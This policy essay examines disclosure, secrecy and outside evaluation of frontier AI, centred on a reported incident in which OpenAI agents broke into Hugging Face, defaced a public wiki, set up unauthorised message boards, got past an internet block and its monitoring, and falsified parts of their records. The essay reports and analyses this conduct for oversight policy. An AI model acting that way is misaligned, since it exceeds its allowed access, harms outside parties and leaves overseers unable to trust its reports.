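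A six-month embargo is a poor fit for a finding about how models fail, though it is reasonable for a method that would help competitors build better products. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by only four to seven months, so other developers may already have released a model with the same fault by the time the finding is published.

OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. Wired reported that the company had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harms of AI, and that at least two employees had left over the restrictions (cited in Bonifield, 2025). This research had little to do with dangerous capabilities. Restrictions that companies defend on safety or commercial grounds can also spare them embarrassment, and outsiders who haven't seen the paper can seldom tell which reason applied.

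Independent evaluators see more than the public does. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice with more data. The three read, or had AI agents read, about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of what the agents under investigation had thought and done.

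On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their exercises. The investigators corrected this account in at least one respect. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them honestly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

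However, OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish.

| What METR wanted to examine or publish | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model mainly responsible | METR could not query it; OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and barred its own researchers too |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Outside the agreed scope |
| Whether it was part of a wider pattern | Outside the agreed scope |
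| The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems | Outside the agreed scope |
| More than 100 verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning | OpenAI allowed 30, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others |
| How OpenAI trained and used the model | METR published part of this; OpenAI redacted the rest |

Locking the model away was prudent, but nobody outside the company can now rerun the tests to see whether the behaviour recurs, so any explanation depends on imperfect records. Most of the transcripts are missing a little of the agent's activity, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

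There was also too much material for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that there should be "dozens of properly independent people" with as much time and access as they need. He pointed out that METR can do this work only while companies choose to let it in. METR largely agrees. It writes that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgments about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

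The four companies in METR's earlier study had an even easier way to avoid scrutiny. To persuade them to take part, METR let any company withdraw without the public finding out, at any point before that company approved its non-public information for the report. METR did win one important concession. The companies could redact their own confidential information, but they had no right to approve the final report. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions.

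### Duties that cover unreleased models

Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill because few laws require a company to let anyone examine an unreleased model. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who covers AI risk, observed in *Landmark new METR report* that no existing regulation is designed to measure the danger of models that are still secret and used inside one company. Some laws require companies to report on such models but leave the measuring to the companies.

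| Rule | Does it cover models used only internally? | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, risk summaries | Yes | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| California's SB 53, incidents | Yes, if the incident is serious enough | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
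| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Mostly not, if the model is purely for research | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| US executive order of 2 June | Yes, if the developer volunteers | Nothing | None |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the clearest duties. Its strictest rules cover developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

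The company writes its own assessment of the risk from internal use and sends a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summary is exempt from public records requests, so officials can read it but independent researchers cannot.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Some agents tried to falsify their records, but OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed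 so far would not have covered the Hugging Face and wiki incidents.

The way OpenAI interprets its duties leaves it some discretion. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both Californian and EU rules, applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. OpenAI had already accepted a broader duty in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches "Critical", the top level of the company's danger scale, whether or not it plans to release the model.

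SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The law would have done little to protect the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, an engineer outside the safety team may not count as a covered employee, and a defaced wiki is much less serious than a catastrophe. Other employment laws might protect these employees, but they would need a lawyer to find out.

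The EU's AI Act has stricter rules on incidents, but they depend more on whether a model is released. The Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the code of practice that OpenAI signed sets the deadlines. But it exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was, in OpenAI's words, "never intended for public release". The Act is more likely to cover the incident because of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, though it did only a small part of the damage.

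The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that thousands of unwanted posts on a public wiki are not clearly either. OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission anyway. The Commission confirmed this in September but would not say when it received the report, so the public cannot tell whether European officials knew about the incident before Reuters did.

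No US federal law in September required OpenAI to disclose either incident. The executive order of 2 June lets developers offer models for review but does not require them to. Securities law can lead companies to disclose some internal information, as when Anthropic told investors how close it was to its own threshold for accelerated research. But securities law is meant to protect investors, so a company has to disclose a safety problem only if it could matter to them.

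In September, OpenAI promised to publish its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, and argued that the industry has no standard for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, replied that companies can no longer be the ones who decide whether to disclose such events. His case is strongest for incidents that reach other people's computers, because a company that decides not to report those is also making that decision for the people it has harmed.

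### Findings that others need

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their internal models. A full account of the Hugging Face attack would teach criminals how to repeat it. Rivals could train their own models on long extracts of a model's reasoning, and could use details of how Anthropic is speeding up its research to speed up their own. A company would probably refuse all outside evaluators if admitting one meant publishing all of this.

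Publishing safety work can make it less useful. ExploitGym's paper and code were online, as is normal for research. Once OpenAI's agents reached the internet, some of them read both to learn how the exercises were scored. A hidden test is often more useful than a public one because those being tested can't study it beforehand.

Oversight, however, requires access for people who can understand the evidence, which is possible without publishing it. METR's investigators read some 1,300 transcripts while the public saw 30 verbatim extracts, but readers could learn that the agents had cooperated, deceived and attacked without seeing the other transcripts. The investigation's main weaknesses were its short visits, its narrow scope and OpenAI's control over both, all of which OpenAI could have fixed without publishing more.

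Keeping the technical details of a software flaw secret usually does little harm for a while. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the flaws its agents had exploited. Only the maker could fix them, and other companies mostly needed the update.

Reports of how a model misbehaves are much less useful when only its developer has them. Other developers use similar training methods and may be about to run similar tests. If they know that agents given impossible tasks tend to cheat, or that agents trained to cooperate may cooperate without permission, they can look for this in their own systems. An attacker gains little from these findings. OpenAI had the first signs of such behavior in late May and published them in late August, and other companies could have been checking their own systems during those three months.

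Earlier publication probably would not have saved Hugging Face, because the warning had not even reached the right people inside OpenAI. Other developers would still have benefited because, as METR notes, agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards.

Developers should also disclose which of their safety assumptions failed. OpenAI's safety case for the September training run relied on a block on internet access and the monitoring behind it. Another developer that relies on similar barriers has an urgent reason to test them, and needs to know only which assumption failed, not how the model got past it.

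To explain to safety researchers why a model began to cheat, a developer may have to describe how it trained the model, which is also what competitors most want to know. OpenAI redacted some of this information from METR's report, but it published a good deal itself, including that cheating became more common during one training run and that training agents to work together probably taught them to communicate in ways it had not intended. Other researchers can look for the same causes in their own models without knowing exactly how OpenAI trained its models, but they cannot check whether OpenAI identified the right causes.

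Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said after the attack that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." His company makes its money from openly shared models, so he would probably think so anyway. But his staff detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were involved, and outside researchers found the wiki by looking through public web pages. Outsiders could discover both problems only because the agents had left the company's network. If an internal model misbehaves without leaving that network, nobody outside will come across the evidence by accident.

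## Rules that limit who decides and for how long

When an internal model misbehaves, outsiders depend on whatever rules its developer has accepted. People whose software contains a flaw known only to a government, or whose bank uses encryption that a few companies know to be weak, likewise depend on the rules that the government or those companies have accepted. Although outsiders cannot judge the secret itself, they can judge the rules for keeping it: who decides, who may see the material, who can appeal, what the holders may do with it, and when the secrecy ends.

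Every choice about these rules has drawbacks. The holder usually understands the danger best and can decide fastest, but it has the most to gain from a particular answer. Outside deciders are slower, and the secret could leak from them too. Extra readers catch more mistakes but increase the risk of a leak. An appeal takes time, and it is useless to people who don't know that a decision affects them. A limit on use has little effect unless somebody watches the users. An end date stops secrecy from lasting for decades, but somebody has to choose the date early, when they know least about the danger.

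### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

American agencies have a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it for spying. "Equities" here means an agency's interests. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the publication partly to criticism over attacks that had allegedly used flaws the government withheld.

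Under the charter, a flaw goes through six steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies' specialists try to reach a compromise.
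4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. It normally meets once a month.
5. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council within five business days.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

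The published criteria fall into four groups. The first covers how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether the vendor will repair it and users will install the repair. The second covers how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether another method would work. The last two cover the damage to relations with companies and with foreign governments if the decision became public. The charter does not weight the criteria, so two boards could apply them honestly to the same flaw and disagree.

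The White House defended keeping some software flaws secret as a way to act against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected. An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had also given up "some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws.

Outsiders have only two figures to judge this by. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the interagency process, and ten of those had been through it in an earlier year, so the annual review does sometimes change the result. The government did not publish how many flaws it kept.

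A high percentage of flaws disclosed is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts a trivial flaw the same as one that gives access to every Windows computer and ignores how long the agency used each flaw first. The flaw behind EternalBlue counts as disclosed, though the NSA reported it to Microsoft only after more than five years.

Critics also object to the board's membership. Its ten members are the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the White House budget office, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Several of them use flaws in their operations, and none represents hospitals or ordinary users. The NSA runs the secretariat, which handles the board's paperwork, even though it often has the greatest stake in the decisions. Two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, proposed in 2016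 that the Department of Homeland Security run the secretariat instead.

The exemptions may matter more. The board does not decide on flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or by certain sensitive operations, and the details of these categories are classified. Agencies can also buy the use of a flaw without learning how it works. The FBI did this in 2016 to open an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, and said it knew too little about the method to submit it for review.

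AI has also increased the number of flaws to review. In the first six weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported about 40 times as many flaws to open-source projects as the US government disclosed through the process in all of 2023. A board that meets monthly cannot debate each flaw at that rate, but it could set rules for whole classes of flaws. For example, it could require automatic disclosure of any flaw that several commercial models can find, since rivals can find those flaws too.

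### A finding with no vendor to repair it

The process works only if somebody can quietly repair the flaw once the government reports it, and nobody can do that for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. Thousands of companies have built the affected algorithm into their products, and a warning that reaches all of them also reaches foreign intelligence services.

The U.S. government's older policy, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), covered flaws that companies or allies disclosed to the government as well as those it found itself, so a report from Anthropic or OpenAI could have qualified. But the policy applied to weaknesses in "products or systems", and an algorithm is arguably neither. No official has said publicly whether the encryption findings of 2026 went through the process.

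The 2017 charter lets agencies publish a remedy without describing the flaw, limit the government's own use of the flaw, or tell allies about it through classified channels. In December, the NSA told operators to change their encryption without describing the flaw, and officials gave Britain the details in secret. It is not public whether anyone has limited the NSA's own use of the findings.

The process also fits this case badly because its decisions bind only government agencies. A company could still publish a finding that the board voted to keep secret, unless a contract or a law stopped it. If the board voted to disclose the finding, the company would already know the method and might have its own reasons not to publish it.

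With some changes, the process could handle such a finding. The board would vote separately on disclosing the remedy, the names of the affected algorithms and the method, because each helps defenders and attackers to a different degree. NIST, which is part of a department already on the board, could organise the repair in place of the vendor. The board would also need a finite deadline, longer than the one for a software maker.

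### Custodians outside the company and the state

An independent custodian has no commercial or foreign-intelligence use for the capabilities it holds. IBBIS is the working example, and Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the right place for work like Glasswing.

Relying on one custodian also means that a thief has to rob only that custodian. In 1979 Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, published a way to divide a secret among several custodians. Suppose the secret is the number where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each custodian receives a different point on the line, away from the axis. One point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but any two points fix the line and reveal the secret. Using a curve that takes three points to fix requires three custodians to agree. Real versions use remainders,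 as Williamson's key exchange does.

If five custodians each held one piece of a secret and any three pieces could recover it, a thief with an independent 5% chance of stealing each piece would have about a 0.1% chance of getting enough of them. Any three honest custodians could still release the secret if the other two refused, so no single company or government could block its release.

Independent custody protects a file, such as a model's weights or the proof of an attack, but it can't stop the people who wrote the proof from sharing what they remember. It therefore suits material that is hard to reconstruct from memory, like the IBBIS data, better than a short mathematical idea. Custodians are also subject to the law where they work. An American court could order an American custodian to hand over its piece, and a company might need export licences to spread the pieces across several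 countries.

### Clearances for independent experts

The NSA is considering clearances as a condition for doing sensitive cryptography research. Governments can also give clearances to people who work for neither the agency nor the company, so that they can check both.

In the 1990s, thirteen of the sixteen members of the National Academies committee studying encryption policy received clearances and classified briefings. They concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without the secret material. Only people who had seen that material could say this with authority, and their conclusion undercut the usual official reply that critics would change their minds if they knew more.

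Clearances shut out most foreigners and also restrict the experts who get them. Cleared scientists must usually submit related writing to officials before publishing it, often for the rest of their lives. They may also have to stay silent about something they could have worked out on their own and discussed freely without a clearance. Academics who have reportedly promised secrecy about the 2026 findings already have this problem.

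A small panel required to publish its conclusions would limit the damage. The Cryptography Incident Review Group came close to this when it privately reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers and then gave a public assessment of them. Nobody has announced a similar review of the unpublished findings.

Outsiders with security clearances could also make appeals possible. The people with the most reason to appeal a secret case do not know it exists. The US court that approves intelligence surveillance faced the same problem, and since 2015 it has kept a list of outside experts, eligible for clearances, whom it can appoint to argue in important cases. A review board could similarly appoint someone to argue for disclosure, with the right to appeal to the National Security Council if they lose.

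### Why an end date is stronger than a review

An annual review and an end date have different effects when a board can't agree. If a board of ten splits five to five, the flaw stays secret under an annual review, because ending the secrecy takes a majority, but becomes public under an end date, because extending the secrecy takes a majority.

Patent secrecy orders show that requiring renewal can be a weak limit. Each order lasts no more than a year, but agencies can renew it as often as they like, and thousands were still in force in 2020.

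Security researchers have enforced disclosure deadlines for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities, normally gives a vendor 90 days and then publishes even if the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days, and the median repair times of the vendors it deals with have stayed just under that limit, which suggests that vendors work to the deadline.

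A deadline of a few months would be reckless for encryption, which takes years to replace. A very distant deadline would achieve little. If outsiders rediscovered the methods at 12.7% a year, the rate that Herr and colleagues measured for software flaws, the secret would have a 58% chance of lasting until the end of 2030 and a 29% chance of lasting until the end of 2035. The rate for mathematics could be quite different, but secrecy becomes less useful each year while it continues to hinder research.

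The end of 2031 would be a defensible date for publishing the methods, because high-value American systems are due to have replaced both their keys and their signatures by then. Publication should come earlier if someone else finds the weakness or attackers start using it. Attackers would know in advance when organisations that had not switched would be exposed, but those organisations would have had five years' notice. The companies could publish a hash of the methods now, as Anthropic did for software flaws.

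### Evaluators inside the companies

Deadlines work for findings, but a developer's strongest model keeps changing, so checking it requires people who are on site all the time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and in November he proposed that the law require every frontier developer to do the same.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a plan to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. The government could block internal use as well as releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic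 had faced something like that in June.

The best argument for such access is that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this kind of testing could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which grew out of behaviour much earlier in development. Apollo earns money from this kind of work, but the facts support its argument. OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages in May, and the main model was never going to be released.

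Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun arranging access for outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR began receiving employee-like access in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

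What Apollo can publish about its work at OpenAI depends on their contract. Apollo has six people there for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR had a similar right at Anthropic to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. These rights are valuable because they let readers tell whether a report found no problems or had findings removed.

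Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR's arrangement with Anthropic is close to worthless because METR is too small, some of its staff are friends with people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Gyges is right about authority but underestimates what access can achieve without it. METR's people at OpenAI corrected the company's account of an incident there after six days. They can do that kind of work without the power to give orders, but only while the company keeps inviting them.

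A law could remove the dependence on invitations, and Anthropic proposed part of that remedy in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. It would also use a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", where companies pick the most lenient evaluator. How to fund evaluation is still unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. A levy on all frontier developers, distributed by a third party, would create less of a conflict of interest than a partnership between an evaluator and the developer it evaluates.

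Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-policing by the industry and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection because it would give government the final decision. It is unclear whether Congress will pass the plan. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but one professor told Stanton he expected the administration to veto any regulation.

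Evaluators would not settle how long a secret lasts or who else gets the model. They are a check on the holder, but each one also becomes a new holder of knowledge that a rival company or a spy would want.

### Sharing across borders

Foreign users of weak encryption need a warning as much as American users do, but a foreign government that received the method for breaking it could read other people's messages. The remedy is the safest thing to share, and the names of the affected algorithms are the next safest. Allies can receive more, as Britain did, but they then need Washington's permission to speak about it.

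Rivals may still cooperate against criminals and terrorists, whom neither side wants to arm. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays on whether the United States and China could coordinate against the misuse of AI by such groups, written by American and Chinese members of a dialogue that began in 2019. Amodei welcomed the two governments' plan for a hotline to report AI incidents. The governments can use a hotline to warn each other that a model has escaped or that an attack is under way without transferring the capability, but they will not use it to share a zero-day that either hopes to use.

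### Using the time instead of extending it

All these rules govern secrets themselves, but others argue that governments should put less effort into keeping secrets and more into making them harmless.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two things a policy might try to control: the frontier and a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever the best model can do at the time, and reaching it always takes enormous resources. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, takes fewer resources every year after somebody first achieves it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls on a fixed capability therefore become more intrusive and less effective over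 time.

Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can train power and water company staff, put the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment or plan for recovery. She does not oppose all restriction. Keeping a new model private for a while lengthens the buffer, as does forecasting a capability before it arrives.

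*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting AI's spread becomes less feasible as more developers appear, so societies should also reduce the harm done at any given level of spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that even nuclear controls, which could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no comparable bottleneck once a model's weights are public.

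The Stimson Center applied the argument to Mythos in June 2026. Besides better patching, it recommended tools that detect intruders by their behaviour, which can work even when nobody knows about the flaw being exploited. It criticised the government for restricting models while proposing to cut CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million. It also worried that each restriction leaves a few companies and agencies with more power over everyone else.

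Castro (2026) extends the case to cryptography in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warning that limits on searching for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. This argument is persuasive for research on the new standards, but less so for publishing an attack on the old ones.

Events since 2025 fit Toner's argument fairly well. There was a buffer between Mythos Preview and Z.ai's open model, but it was short, and open-source maintainers could not use much of it. Having more people to write and check fixes would have helped them more than extra months of secrecy.

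Toner acknowledges that resilience has limits. If AI advances very quickly, the buffers may be too short for people to adapt. Some defences, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, may not be ready in time however much is spent on them. Her argument also doesn't cover the danger that a developer loses control of its own model, or the lead a company gains by using its best model for research. Both concern the frontier, where the work of outside evaluators matters more than an end date.

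### Four arrangements compared

The table scores each arrangement from 0 to 2 on each part of its design. A 2 means a clear public rule suited to the danger, a 1 means a partial rule, and a 0 means no effective public limit on the holder. Project Glasswing is scored as it stood in April, before the application form. The totals simplify by weighting all five parts equally, and a low total indicates weak rules but doesn't prove that secrecy was wrong. The encryption methods deserve secrecy for now more than anything else in the table. IBBIS also had the easiest task, because the screening companies already had their fix.

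| Part of the design | Project Glasswing | June export order | Encryption findings | IBBIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 0: Anthropic alone, which also sells the model | 0: Commerce alone, without interagency review | 0: the companies and the NSA, in private | 1: experts at a non-profit, though a co-author of the paper works there |
| Who may see or use it | 1: a sensible stated aim, but most members unnamed | 0: nationality, which barred British safety testers | 0: no public list or criteria | 2: three tiers, with stated requirements for applicants |
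| Who can appeal | 0: no known route for those left out | 1: a customer sued, but the case ended without a ruling | 0: no known route | 1: reasons and a right of reply, but to IBBIS itself |
| What use is allowed | 1: partners promised defensive work, but the NSA reportedly prepared attacks | 0: the order covered every use, even routine writing | 1: the companies promised safeguards; no public limit on the NSA | 1: applicants declare a use and sign an agreement, with no public sign of later checks |
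| When secrecy ends | 1: hashes let outsiders check each flaw after repair, but the list had no end date | 0: no end date; Commerce withdrew it after 18 days by choice | 0: no date announced | 1: release once the danger has passed, with no fixed date |
| Total out of 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
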